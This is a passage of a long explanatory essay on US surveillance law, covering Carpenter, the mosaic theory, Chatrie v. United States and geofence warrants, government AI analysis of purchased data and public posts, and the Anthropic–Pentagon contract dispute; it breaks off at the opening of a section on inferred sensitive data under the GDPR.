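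The government relied mainly on the third-party doctrine, which the Court had developed in the 1970s for bank records and dialled phone numbers. Roberts declined to extend it to location records. He reasoned that they reveal far more, and that people do not really choose to share them, because a phone creates them whenever it is on and modern life is hardly possible without one. The low cost of tracking was therefore only part of the reason for the decision. Police can also obtain bank records cheaply, and *Carpenter* left the rule for those unchanged.

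The Court held that obtaining seven days of records was enough to count as a search and did not decide whether police could obtain fewer days without a warrant. The seven-day figure came from one of the two court orders, which asked the phone company Sprint for seven days of data, though Sprint produced only two days. Roberts described the decision as narrow and said it did not call ordinary security cameras into question.

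### Putting a price on surveillance

Alito gave no figures for the cost of surveillance, but Bankston and Soltani (2014) did in *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance*. The title comes from Alito's joke that matching a GPS tracker in the 1790s would have required a very small, very patient constable hidden in a coach. The paper estimates that an FBI agent costs about $50 an hour and assumes that it takes five agents to follow someone unnoticed.

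| Method | Cost per hour over 1 day | Cost per hour over 28 days | Total for 28 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent on foot | $50.00 | $50.00 | $33,600 |
| Five agents on foot | $250.00 | $250.00 | $168,000 |
| One car, two agents | $105.00 | $105.00 | $70,560 |
| Five cars, one agent each | $275.00 | $275.00 | $184,800 |
| Beeper, followed by one car | $113.33 | $105.30 | $70,760 |
| GPS device | $10.00 | $0.36 | $240 |
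| Phone location from T-Mobile | $4.17 | $4.17 | $2,800 |
| Phone location from AT&T | $5.21 | $1.19 | $800 |
| Phone location from Sprint | $1.25 | $0.04 | $30 |

The phone figures are what the companies charged police in 2009. All the estimates are marginal costs, so they leave out the price of the cars and tracking equipment.

Following Jones in five cars for 28 days, or 672 hours, would have cost $184,800. Tracking him with a GPS device would have cost $240, made up of $200 for two agents to spend an hour installing it and an hour removing it, and $40 for the monthly service fee. The cars cost 770 times as much as the GPS device but only about 2.6 times as much as a beeper, because two agents still have to drive behind a beeper.

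Bankston and Soltani propose that a new technique violates a reasonable expectation of privacy if it costs no more than a tenth as much as the old one. This rule fits the cases, since the beeper in *Knotts* falls well short of a tenfold saving, while GPS and phone records easily exceed it. Lower costs also let the police follow many more people. The FBI had 3,000 GPS trackers in use when the Supreme Court decided *Jones*. Following that many people in person would have taken 15,000 agents at any one time, more than the 13,785 the bureau had.

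Bankston and Soltani's tenfold cost rule is much stricter on police than Alito's opinion. A GPS device costs $240 whether police use it for a day or a month, so a five-car team costs ten times as much as GPS after about nine hours, and a beeper team does after about 21 hours. They favour comparing each technique with the previous generation of technology, which for GPS means beepers. But if tracking became five times cheaper in each of two generations, it would end up 25 times cheaper without triggering the rule. Bankston and Soltani admit that the factor of ten is somewhat arbitrary, and they do not want cost to be the only test.

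They also left out the cost of reading the data. Somebody had to go through Jones's 2,000 pages. If language models cut that cost as much as they did for Reddit comments, the saving would easily pass the tenfold test. However, Bankston and Soltani applied their rule only to location tracking and left data mining for later work.

### Kerr's case against the mosaic

Kerr explains why courts respond to falling costs with a broader theory he calls equilibrium-adjustment. In his account, judges tighten Fourth Amendment rules when technology gives the police much more power and loosen them when it helps criminals escape detection, in both cases to restore the earlier balance. That balance can be whatever existed just before the new technology arrived, not necessarily the one in 1791, when the states ratified the amendment.

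Kerr filed *Brief of Professor Orin S. Kerr as Amicus Curiae* (2026) in support of the government in a later phone-location case. In it, he describes *Carpenter* as an example of the Court limiting the third-party doctrine because applying it mechanically would have vastly expanded the government's power to watch people.

Although this account supports *Carpenter*, Kerr wants courts to abandon the mosaic theory. He mainly objects that nobody knows how much surveillance is too much. If taking a week of records is a search, he asks, may the police take six days and 23 hours of records, then do the same again? Must they wait a week in between? He says that after 15 years, appeals courts still decide in hindsight whether something like a search seems to have happened, when an officer needs to know beforehand.

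It is also unclear which tools the theory covers. Bankston and Soltani report Kerr's complaint that nobody had coherently explained how to apply the *Jones* opinions beyond GPS. *Maynard* had left open whether the theory applied even to officers watching by eye.

Grouping the observations is harder still. Suppose detectives have three days of GPS data, two days of phone records and a week of footage from a shop's camera. Courts would have to decide whether to count all of it together, and whether to include what another police force already knows. Kerr thinks this problem cannot be solved, because "the invasiveness of new facts always depends on what else we know". An address, for example, may mean nothing to an officer until a colleague mentions that it is a clinic.

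Defenders of the theory have tried to keep its concern with combined information without making judges decide how many days of tracking are too many. *The Right to Quantitative Privacy* (Gray and Citron, 2013) proposes a test based on whether a technology makes broad, indiscriminate surveillance possible. If it does, police could not have unrestricted access to it, even for a short time. This answers the objection about duration, but judges would still have to decide which technologies qualify.

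Slobogin (2012), in *Making the Most of United States v. Jones in a Surveillance Society*, proposes implementing the mosaic theory by statute. A legislature can choose a limit in hours without deriving it from the Constitution, just as it chooses a speed limit. Police could still make repeated requests for just under the limit, unless the statute also specified how to add them up. Bankston and Soltani offer their cost rule partly as a reply to another of Kerr's criticisms, that people's expectations are a poor guide because few know how common surveillance is. Under their rule, judges can check costs without asking what anyone expects.

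Kerr's objections are strong against any rule that makes surveillance a search only after it has lasted a certain length of time. For phone-location records, the Supreme Court has since avoided that problem by holding in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) that obtaining even two hours of data is a search. Kerr's objections do much less to show that combining observations is harmless. If a fact's importance depends on what else the police know, having a large collection of facts can make each new one more revealing.

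### Dots over Baltimore

In 2020 the Baltimore police and a private company flew planes over the city for up to 12 hours a day. EPIC, a privacy group that had filed a brief in the case, reported in *4th Circuit Rules That Baltimore Warrantless Aerial Surveillance Program Violates Fourth Amendment* (2021) that the planes' cameras captured 32 square miles of the city every second. People and vehicles appeared only as dots, and police used the images to trace those near violent crimes.

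The local group Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle and two residents sued. A three-judge panel of the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Maryland, first ruled 2–1 for the police. *En Banc Court Shoots Down Aerial Surveillance Program* (2021), a post on a blog about the court, summarises the majority's reasoning: although the planes covered 90% of the city, the images could not identify anyone and showed only short stretches of movement in public.

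The full court reversed that ruling by eight votes to seven in *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department* (2021). It held that looking at the data was a search because the programme "enables police to deduce from the whole of individuals' movements". The city had already let the six-month trial lapse.

The mosaic theory was more clearly decisive in the Baltimore case than in *Carpenter*, where investigators started with a suspect's phone number. No single photograph of Baltimore identified anyone. But a dot that leaves a house in the morning and returns in the evening probably represents someone who lives there, and police can look up the address. Police can thus deanonymise a person from a route through the city, just as someone might from a set of forum posts.

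If what counts as a search depends on what police can deduce, it may change as their tools improve. Software that follows every dot in a set of photographs might reveal a great deal to police, even if an officer following each dot by hand would learn little. A judge could consider only the tools that the police actually had, but *Carpenter* weighs against this because Roberts wrote that the rule must allow for more sophisticated systems "already in use or in development".

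## Chatrie v. United States: when two hours of location data is a search

*Carpenter* left open whether police could obtain less than a week of phone-location records without a warrant. On June 29, 2026, in *Chatrie v. United States*, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that obtaining even two hours of these records is a search. The police had also used the records in a new way, starting with a place and a time to look for a suspect, whereas in *Carpenter* they already knew whose movements they wanted.

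### From 19 phones to three names

At about 4:50 p.m. on May 20, 2019, a man with a gun took $195,000 from a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, and left on foot. Witnesses and camera footage indicated he had come from the corner of a neighbouring church, apparently talking on a phone. The police learned nothing more, and in June they obtained a geofence warrant, which orders a company to hand over data about the phones inside a virtual boundary at a particular time.

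Investigators sent the warrant to Google. More than 500 million people had switched on Google's Location History service, which logged a phone's position about every two minutes, even when nobody was using the phone, and stored the results on Google's servers. Google received its first geofence warrant in 2016. It received 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. Google and law enforcement had agreed on a procedure in which investigators learned names only at the end. The warrant in this case covered a circle of about 17 acres, with a radius of 150 metres, which also included the church.

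| Step | Period covered | Area covered | Users | Names given? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4:20–5:20 p.m. | Inside the circle | 19 | No |
| 2 | 3:50–5:50 p.m. | Inside and outside the circle | 9 | No |
| 3 | No new location data | None | 3 | Yes |

Okello Chatrie was one of the three. His phone had entered the circle about ten minutes before the robbery and headed for a residential area right after it. He pleaded guilty but appealed the use of the location data, according to UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026).

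The warrant gave officers almost no criteria for narrowing the list. They first asked for the extra data and account details of all 19 users, and cut the number only because Google insisted. The second step covered nine users, and the data for three of them showed trips to or from homes, a school and a hospital. Google had withheld the users' names, but a route to or from someone's home may identify them anyway.

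The trial judge thought the warrant was unconstitutional but admitted the evidence because the officers had relied on the warrant in good faith. On appeal, the Fourth Circuit's judges split seven to seven on whether the police had conducted a search at all.

### More precise records, available in hindsight

Justice Kagan wrote for a majority of five, with Chief Justice Roberts and Justices Sotomayor, Kavanaugh and Jackson. Justice Gorsuch agreed with the result for different reasons. Kagan argued that all the Court's concerns about the phone records in *Carpenter* applied at least as strongly to Location History.

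Location History placed a phone within about 20 metres and could estimate which floor of a building it was on. A circle with a 20-metre radius is about 1/250 the size of the smallest area in *Carpenter*. Location History also typically recorded a phone's location 720 times a day, compared with 101 for Carpenter's records, so one day of it contains slightly more readings than a week of Carpenter's (707). But two hours contains only about 60 readings, so precision alone would not have made Chatrie's records as revealing as a week of Carpenter's.

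Kagan's second point was that police could reconstruct anyone's past movements "with no real effort". Roberts had observed in *Carpenter* that phone companies had in effect tailed every future suspect, and Kagan extended this to places. By the time police take an interest in a crime scene, a protest march or a private home, Google has already recorded who was there.

This is a larger change than the fall in the cost of following a car. Bankston and Soltani could compare GPS with a team of detectives because both follow a chosen person from the time surveillance begins. No number of detectives could have gone back to May 20 and watched everyone near the credit union. The police had already tried the older ways of finding out who had been there, questioning witnesses and checking the cameras.

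Kagan also considered Location History more personal than a phone company's records. People used it to look up a restaurant or remember when they had visited a friend, and they could edit it. She compared it to emails, photographs and calendars, which people regard as their own even when Google stores them.

### No grace period for short surveillance

The government mainly argued that collecting two hours of location data is not a search because the data reveals too little. A stop at a doctor's office, it said, does not show why the person went. Kagan replied that people reasonably expect to keep the visit itself private, especially if the doctor is a psychiatrist or the building is an abortion clinic. Police can also choose which two hours to examine, so they could pick the time of a political rally and learn who attended.

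She added that Fourth Amendment protection had never depended on how much the police found out. The Court had treated a heat scan of a house as a search even though it revealed nothing intimate, and had done the same with the recordings in *Katz*, which lasted only 18 minutes.

Kagan also pointed out that the police took the two hours from a database of all a user's movements, so investigators could decide afterwards which part they wanted. She thought this made short requests more useful to the police without making their power any less intrusive. She called that power a "virtual panopticon", after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which unseen guards could watch every inmate.

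A time limit would also be hard to apply, for much the same reasons Kerr had given against the mosaic theory. If police were allowed six hours of data, they could take 6 a.m. to noon and then 12:30 to 6:30 p.m. In his brief, Kerr advised the Court not to rely on the short duration and argued that Chatrie should lose because he had chosen to turn the service on. The majority rejected a time limit, as Kerr advised, but ruled for Chatrie.

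The government also relied on *Knotts*, where the Court held that following a beeper for hours was not a search. Kagan answered that the beeper was crude and that the Court's reasoning had depended on the car being on public roads, while phones also go indoors. At oral argument the government conceded that tracking someone into a home for two hours would "probably" be a search, but pointed out that Chatrie had not gone home. Kagan replied that officers cannot know in advance what the data will show, so whether they are conducting a search cannot depend on what it shows.

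### What is left of the third-party doctrine

The government also argued that the third-party doctrine applied because Chatrie had voluntarily given his location to Google. Unlike the records in *Carpenter*, which phones create automatically, Location History was optional, and only about a third of Google account holders had turned it on.

Kagan doubted this was a free choice. Google asked people repeatedly and warned Android users that their devices would not "work correctly" without the service. When asking, it did not explain how often it would record their location or that it might give the data to the government. She also thought popularity was an unworkable test. The government had suggested that the case would be much closer if 80% of users had signed up, which would mean that people could lose constitutional protection when an app became less popular.

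She noted that almost everything people do on a phone, including sending an email or saving a photo, requires a deliberate act that gives data to a company. She concluded that people do not lose protection "just by doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do".

Read literally, that would cover far more than location. But the Court left its bank and telephone decisions in place, and its holding covers only phone-location records. Justice Alito, dissenting, asked where the boundary now lies. He thought Amazon purchases, Google searches and Venmo payments still fell under the third-party doctrine, although they can reveal as much about a person as location does. Gorsuch asked whether the majority meant to give the doctrine "a quiet burial" for anything people share through phone apps.

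Lawyers disagree about how far the decision goes. Dorf on Law's *Breaking Down Chatrie v. US, the Supreme Court’s Landmark Fourth Amendment Decision* (2026) says it sharply limits the doctrine. Just Security's *Fencing with Fourth Amendment* (2026) calls it "narrow and incremental" and notes that the Court has never fully explained why bank records differ from location records. In Stanford Law School's *Stanford’s Orin Kerr on Court’s Decision Requiring Warrant for Google Location Data*, Kerr calls the opinion surprising and suggests that people may now have more constitutional privacy on their phones than in their homes.

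The National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers (NACDL), whose Fourth Amendment Center litigated the case, offers a way to draw the boundary in its practice advisory, *Chatrie v. United States: What Defense Counsel Need to Know*. The advisory identifies two questions in Kagan's reasoning: how sensitive the data are, including whether users think of them as their own, and whether users really wanted the company to see or use them. Stored photographs clearly qualify for protection under both. Search queries are harder because they can be very private, but a search engine has to read them to answer. Colorado's supreme court has treated Google searches as private, while Pennsylvania's has disagreed.

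Machine inference affects the first question much more than the second. A year of card payments might show a person's religion, politics and medical appointments, but someone used to have to work through the entries to see this. As models make that easier, more kinds of record become as revealing as location data. But customers still want the bank to use the information to make their payments. If courts require both conditions, bank records could remain unprotected however much a model can infer from them.

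### Gorsuch's property theory and the dissents

Gorsuch would abandon the expectation-of-privacy test and ask whether the police had searched something that belonged to Chatrie. He thought they had, because Google's terms called Location History the user's information, Chatrie could edit, export or delete it, and Virginia law treats computer data as property. No other justice joined him. The law professor Matthew Tokson argues in *Chatrie and the Supreme Court's Embrace of Privacy Doctrine* (Dorf on Law, 2026) that a property test, applied strictly, would not cover much sensitive information, such as web-browsing data and records of who contacted whom.

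Gorsuch also asked why tracking someone digitally for an hour or two is a search when tailing him in person for just as long is not. The best answer is Kagan's argument about the database. An officer would have had to decide to follow Chatrie before the robbery, and could have followed only a few people. With Google's records, police can decide weeks later whom to track, choosing from everyone who was there.

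Justice Alito objected to deciding the case because he thought the ruling would not help Chatrie and concerned a procedure that Google had already made obsolete. On the merits, he would have applied the third-party doctrine, because the data covered only two hours, the geofence centred on a public place, and Chatrie had opted in. Justice Barrett agreed with him on those points and wrote separately that she had "no quarrel" with *Carpenter*. Justice Thomas joined only the part of Alito's dissent that objected to deciding the case.

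Alito complained, in a passage no other justice joined, that all that now mattered was whether a technology unknown in "an earlier age" let police obtain location information easily. He exaggerated, since Kagan also relied on how revealing the records were and how people used them. But ease was an important part of her argument, and she supported it by quoting Alito's opinion in *Jones*.

### Has the mosaic theory ended?

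In *Chatrie and the Future of Digital Privacy*, the law firm Stevens & Lee suggests that the decision "may spell the practical end" of the mosaic theory, because courts had struggled to decide how many days of data were too many, and two hours is now enough. The firm is right about phone-location records, since judges no longer have to add up days. Kagan's statement that the quantity of information does not matter also conflicts with the theory.

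Kagan's argument about the database, however, depends on the same worry about combined information. The judges in *Maynard* considered the month of movements that police had collected, while Kagan looked at everything police could have collected. She treated obtaining a small extract as a search partly because it came from such a complete record. Her approach is close to Gray and Citron's proposal to judge a technology by the surveillance it makes possible.

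The dissenters thought police had to collect a large amount of location data to conduct a search. Alito distinguished *Carpenter*, reasoning that two hours of data could not reveal all of a person's movements, and Barrett joined that passage. In 2012 Alito had thought four weeks of tracking was "surely" long enough to be a search, and he now thought two hours was "surely" too short. He and Kagan agreed that a comprehensive record is especially intrusive, but disagreed about whether police have to take a large part of it before the Fourth Amendment applies.

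Alito also raised a problem that the majority did not address. He noted in a footnote that one company may now provide a person's phone plan, maps, payments and shopping, and has good commercial reasons to combine the records. He worried that courts would find it harder to draw lines between location data and other records. A defender of the mosaic theory could instead argue from the same facts that if the company keeps a single profile, judges should consider what the whole profile reveals.

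The mosaic theory also still matters where a single observation is not a search, as when a camera on a public road photographs a number plate that any passer-by could see. The NACDL advises defence lawyers to cite *Chatrie* against networks of these cameras because even short surveillance can now be a search. But it also makes a mosaic argument, that the cameras together can reconstruct all of a person's past movements. By Kagan's reasoning, obtaining two hours of data from cameras covering an entire city might be a search, while obtaining two hours from one shop's camera probably would not be.

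### The warrant and the return to the Fourth Circuit

The police had a warrant, but the Supreme Court did not decide whether it was valid. A warrant requires probable cause and must describe the search specifically enough to limit what officers may do. Chatrie argues that the first step failed because Google had to search the records of all its Location History users to find 19. According to Just Security, he compares this to a warrant to open every safe deposit box in a bank because one might contain something illegal. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, considers all geofence warrants unconstitutional for similar reasons, and the Supreme Court seems to have left that view in place.

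If courts accepted the argument generally, police would also lose tower dumps, which list every phone that connected to one antenna, and keyword warrants, which police use to identify people who searched for a given term. Kagan did not indicate her view. Jackson, joined by Sotomayor, would have struck down at least the second and third steps, because officers chose whom to investigate further without going back to a magistrate. Kerr had argued that the first step was probably valid and that the second step's validity was unclear.

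Chatrie's conviction will probably stand whatever the answer. Courts generally admit evidence that officers obtained by reasonably relying on a warrant, even if the warrant was defective, and the UNC School of Government thinks this exception will almost certainly apply. Carpenter won in the Supreme Court but later lost for a similar reason.

The case is back before the Fourth Circuit. Law360's *Ex-Judge, Law Profs Urge 4th Circ. To Limit Digital Warrants* reports that a former federal magistrate judge and a group of law professors have asked the court to find the warrant too broad. The court had set the case for argument by October 20, according to Mealey's *4th Circuit Sets Argument In Remanded Geofence Warrant Case* (2026).

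The NACDL is encouraging lawyers to use the ruling in other cases, including those involving tower dumps, devices that imitate cell towers, and warrants for the names of everyone who asked an AI chatbot about a certain subject. These are defence arguments, and some are much closer to *Chatrie* than others. A tower dump involves phone locations, as in *Chatrie*, while a chatbot query raises the same difficulty as a Google search. The ruling does not settle whether police may buy location data instead of demanding it.

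### Google moves the data to people's phones

By the time the Court ruled, police could no longer run this search. Resch recounts in *Beyond Geofence Warrants* that Google announced in December 2023 that it would move Location History from its servers to users' own devices. Google finished the move by July 2025 and told the Court that it could no longer answer geofence warrants for the data. It had objected to more than 3,000 such warrants on constitutional grounds.

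The change made it hard again to find out who had been near a crime. Police who already have a suspect can seek a warrant to search that person's phone, but they can no longer ask Google which of its users were near a bank. Users lost little, since they could still see their own history.

A judge can allow a narrow geofence warrant for a murder and refuse one for a political rally, but Google now has no Location History to hand over in either case. Unlike Surden's latent barriers, the barrier here depends on a decision by Google, which the company could reverse.

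Other companies still collect location data. The UNC School of Government cites Starbucks, whose privacy notice mentions precise locations and sets no specific limit on how long the company may keep them. Apple, Lyft, Snapchat and Uber had received geofence warrants, though Google was the only company known to have answered any. The *Chatrie* ruling matters more than Google's redesign for data on these companies' servers, because police will now generally need a valid warrant to demand that data.

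## Government analysis of public posts and purchased data

*Chatrie* limits what the government may demand from a company. It does not stop agencies from reading public posts. Just Security notes that it also leaves open whether agencies may buy location records from data brokers, which are companies that collect and sell information about people they have no direct relationship with. Neither practice requires an agency to compel anyone to hand over data, and the agency can then use a model to draw inferences from what it has gathered.

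### Is an inference a search?

In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), federal agents scanned a house in Oregon with a thermal imager from across the street. They found that part of the roof and one wall were unusually warm and concluded that the owner was growing marijuana under powerful lamps. The four dissenting justices thought the agents had only measured heat that had left the house and drawn an inference from it. Justice Scalia, writing for the majority, rejected the idea that "inference insulates a search". Chief Justice Roberts later quoted that phrase in *Carpenter*.

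In both cases, though, the Court treated the way the government got the data as the search. The government's reliance on inference did not excuse that search, but Scalia agreed with the dissenters in a *Kyllo* footnote that an inference alone is not a search. *Kyllo* is therefore less useful to someone who objects to the analysis of public posts than its best-known phrase suggests.

The argument that such analysis is never a search rests on this distinction. The Fourth Amendment governs how officers get information, and once they have it lawfully, they may analyze it as much as they like. A detective who reads an open cycling forum and works out that a nurse works nights has not intruded on anything, and software that does the same is only more efficient. Kerr's objection to the mosaic theory is also stronger here, because judges would not even have days of tracking to count. If analysis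 could be a search, officers would have to know which rereading of a file, or which added data set, required a warrant.

Agencies also argue that *Carpenter* covers only records the government forces a company to produce, not records it buys, according to Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*. The U.S. Supreme Court's wording in *Chatrie* gives some support to each side. The Court wrote that police conducted a search when they "gained access" to the location data, which would include buying it, but also that police intrude on privacy "when they demand the information", which would exclude purchases.

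The opposing argument starts from the amendment's purpose, which the Court described in *Chatrie* as placing "obstacles in the way of a too permeating police surveillance". Labour used to be one of those obstacles. According to Just Security, an Army programme during the Vietnam War needed some 1,500 agents to keep files on at least 100,000 Americans. At the $0.59 per account that Du and colleagues paid, a model could profile 100,000 people from their posts for $59,000. The comparison is rough, because the Army's agents also infiltrated political groups.

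Analysis of purchased records can also reveal as much as a search would. In StateScoop's *AI-driven data inferencing is outpacing state privacy protections, watchdogs warn*, Sara Geoghegan of EPIC gives the example of location data showing three-hour visits to a dialysis centre three times a week, which suggest kidney disease. Police would generally need a warrant to demand that data from a phone company, but they could learn the same thing without one by buying it.

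Models also let analysts start with a trait and look for people who have it. Older systems mostly linked records that shared a name or phone number, but an analyst can ask a model who in a data set is likely to join an immigration protest. This resembles a geofence search, which starts with a place and looks for people who were there.

The case for requiring a warrant is strong when the government buys location data. A sale shows that the company agreed to share the records, but it is weak evidence that the phone's owner did, and Kagan doubted that users freely chose to share their location with Google. The case is weaker for public posts, because the people who wrote them chose to publish them. The Baltimore decision comes closest to treating analysis as a search, but in that case the police had arranged for the planes to take the photographs. People who object to the monitoring of public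 posts have relied more on the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

### Monitoring visa holders' posts

In October 2025 the United Automobile Workers (UAW) and two other unions sued the State Department, the Department of Homeland Security and other agencies over online monitoring of visa holders and permanent residents. In their *Supplemented Amended Complaint* (2026), the unions allege that the government uses AI and other automated tools to find views it dislikes, and threatens to punish people who express them. The UAW has about 120,000 members in higher education, including many noncitizens.

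Officials have openly said that they look for certain views. In July 2025 the White House adviser Stephen Miller wrote that officials were "working continuously" to find foreigners who "espouse hatred for America" and to revoke or deny their visas. In August the immigration agency USCIS announced that it would consider anti-Americanism when deciding applications, saying that America's benefits "should not be given to those who despise the country".

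The use of AI is less well established. The unions allege it, and so does EFF, the digital-rights group that helps represent them, but the court has not yet tested the claim. The unions say the programme covers millions of people, which makes the use of AI plausible but doesn't prove it. Manual profiling took an hour per account in Du and colleagues' study. At that rate, checking a million accounts once would occupy 500 people for a year, which a large government could afford. Checking them every month would take 6,000 people. The study's AutoProfiler system would cost about $590,000 for each round, so cheap inference matters most if the government wants to monitor accounts repeatedly.

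The unions allege that USCIS requires applicants already in the country to disclose their social media accounts, so the government may not need a model to work out who owns an account. They also allege that people renewing visas from inside the United States must make their profiles public, and that officials count a refusal against them. If so, the government is making people remove privacy settings that a model could not get past by inference.

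A model would then have to judge what the posts mean. It is much harder to check whether a post is hostile to America than whether its author lives in Melbourne, because reasonable people will disagree about what is hostile. Engelmann and Nissenbaum warn about forcing complicated concepts onto convenient data, and their warning applies here. If software wrongly flagged 1% of a million people, officials would have 10,000 false leads to review. Just Security points out that an analyst may fear blame for ignoring a correct flag more than for acting on a false one.

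The unions say that members have deleted accounts, erased old posts, avoided protests and stepped down from union positions. They also report that some prospective members decided not to join, and that some citizens stopped speaking out online for fear of exposing noncitizen relatives. The unions need to show harm, but their claims are consistent with officials' public threats. People could be deterred even if the software worked badly, because the effect depends on what they believe the government can do.

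On October 1, 2026, Judge Hellerstein refused to dismiss the case. He held that the unions could sue for themselves and on behalf of their members, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *International Union, United Automobile, Aerospace and Agricultural Implement Workers of America*. He did not decide whether the programme works as the unions describe or whether it is unlawful, and by mid-November he had not ordered the government to stop anything.

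In a related case that has gone further, researchers challenged a State Department policy of having consular officers examine visa applicants' past work in areas such as content moderation and fact-checking. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute, which represents the researchers, the department extended the policy in December 2025 to permanent residents, who could face deportation. In July 2026 Chief Judge Boasberg paused the policy, finding that it discriminated by viewpoint. The ruling did not depend on AI, but it shows that the First Amendment can limit what officials do with public information if challengers show that the officials are punishing a viewpoint. The First Amendment gives much less protection to someone whom an agency profiles for a neutral reason, such as suspected tax fraud.

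### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. Anthropic's terms barred their use for mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic told a court in its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) that the department first asked it to allow "all lawful uses" in September 2025. On February 24, 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree, and the company refused.

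Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the refusal in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He wrote that the government can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and that AI can combine this "scattered, individually innocuous data" into a picture of anyone's life. A contract that forbade only illegal surveillance would therefore still permit the kind he was worried about. He did support using AI for lawful foreign intelligence.

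Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations for the Pentagon, called the surveillance issue a red herring in an interview with Pirate Wires (2026). He pointed out that AI companies themselves buy databases and "scrape the internet at mass scale", and asked why his department could not. He said domestic surveillance was the job of the FBI and Homeland Security. According to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell had said in February that the department had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal.

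Both sides could be sincere, because they may have meant different things by "surveillance". If surveillance means only what the law forbids, the Pentagon can promise not to do it and still analyse all the data it buys. Michael's comparison with AI companies is partly fair, since they do collect personal information on a vast scale, but they cannot arrest or deport the people whose posts they use to train models.

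The evidence about what the Pentagon wanted is uneven:

- The department has acknowledged buying commercial data, though not how much, according to Just Security. Journalists reported in 2020 that US Special Operations Command had bought location data taken from apps, including a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads.
- An April 2026 court order, reproduced by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), confirms that the Pentagon acted against Anthropic because it would not authorise mass domestic surveillance or lethal autonomous warfare.
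- The New York Times reported that the Pentagon specifically wanted Claude to collect and analyse bulk commercial data on Americans, such as location and browsing records. Scott, who directs EPIC's work on surveillance, quotes the report. The Decoder adds that Anthropic offered to let the National Security Agency use its models on classified foreign-intelligence material instead. These are press accounts of private talks.

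The Pentagon would not accept a contract that ruled out using Claude for mass surveillance, but none of this shows that it used Claude that way or planned to.

Such a clause would also have been hard to enforce. Anthropic told the court that once Claude runs on military systems, the company cannot see how officials use it or make them follow its policy. That countered the Pentagon's charge that Anthropic wanted a veto over operations, but this lack of control also means the ban depended on the department's compliance.

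Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, which barred its products from military contracts. In August 2026 a federal judge in California ruled against one designation, and the government was expected to appeal, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). On September 25 the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation 2–1, holding that Hegseth had not exceeded his authority. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case in October, and it was still pending in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The lawsuits concern procurement law and alleged retaliation, so they will not settle whether the government needs a warrant to analyse purchased data.

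In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight other companies for "lawful operational use" of their AI. Just Security notes that OpenAI, one of the eight, says its agreement bans mass domestic surveillance. The protection this offers depends on whether the ban covers purchased data.

### Rules on buying data

The government has a reasonable case for analysing purchased data. Advertisers and foreign intelligence services can buy the same records, so a ban would leave American agencies knowing less than their adversaries. The analysis may also help agencies find spies or terrorists they could not have named in advance. Officials also argue that elected governments, not software companies, should decide how to use lawful tools. That is a good argument for having Congress decide the matter rather than leaving it to Anthropic's contracts.

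Intelligence agencies largely set their own limits. A 2024 policy framework calls for extra protection of sensitive commercial data, but each agency decides what counts as a "substantial" volume of Americans' personal information and which safeguards to apply, such as deleting information that identifies Americans. Just Security objects that the framework does not address how models may weaken such safeguards, and the experiments on redacted interviews support that concern. In June 2026 the Trump administration replaced President Biden's rules on national-security AI with a memorandum that requires agencies to respect privacy law without specifying how.

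Congress has come close to adopting stricter rules several times. Its main proposals cover data purchases and Section 702, a law that lets agencies obtain foreigners' communications from American companies without a warrant. Agencies also collect Americans' messages to those foreigners.

| Proposal | Restricts buying data | Requires a warrant to search for Americans in Section 702 data | Result |
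|---|---|---|---|
| House amendment to the defence bill, 2023 | Yes | No | Passed the House unopposed but did not become law |
| Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, 2024 | Yes | No | Passed the House; the Senate did not take it up |
| House warrant amendment, 2024 | No | Yes | Failed on a 212–212 tie |
| Government Surveillance Reform Act, 2026 | Yes | Yes | Pending |

The *Government Surveillance Reform Act of 2026* includes the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act as its second title (Senator Wyden's office, 2026). In a summary from Representative Lofgren's office, the bill's sponsors cite AI as one reason existing law is out of date. POGO, a watchdog group, also supports the SAFE Act, a rival bill by Senators Durbin and Lee that addresses both issues.

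The warrant proposal goes further than a ban on purchases in one respect, because it would restrict what agencies look for in Section 702 messages they already hold lawfully. Congress could apply the same requirement to purchased data without waiting for a court to rule that analysis is a search under the Fourth Amendment. Such a rule would be easier to enforce than one about what officials infer, because agencies can log each query.

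The reform bill's chances depend on the renewal of Section 702, which lapsed on June 12, 2026. Collection continues under a one-year certification that a court approved in March (*The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*, 2026). In November intelligence officials asked Congress to restore the law. Supporters hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill before the takeover of a new Democratic majority, which would probably want reforms (Baratta, 2026, *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*). If they succeed without accepting a ban on data purchases, reformers will lose their best opportunity to pass one.

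## Inferred sensitive data under the GDPR: the Lithuanian declarations case

Americans who object to an inference usually have to challenge how the government got the underlying data. The GDPR binds companies as well as most public bodies, and it can restrict data because of what someone could infer from them. The leading case came from Lithuania, where an anti-corruption law required the names of officials' partners to be published online.

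In *OT v Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (2022), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that publishing such a name can disclose special category data, which Article 9 of the GDPR protects most strictly. Special category data cover racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, trade union membership, genetic data, biometric data used to identify someone, health, sex life and sexual orientation.

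### A partner's name on a public website

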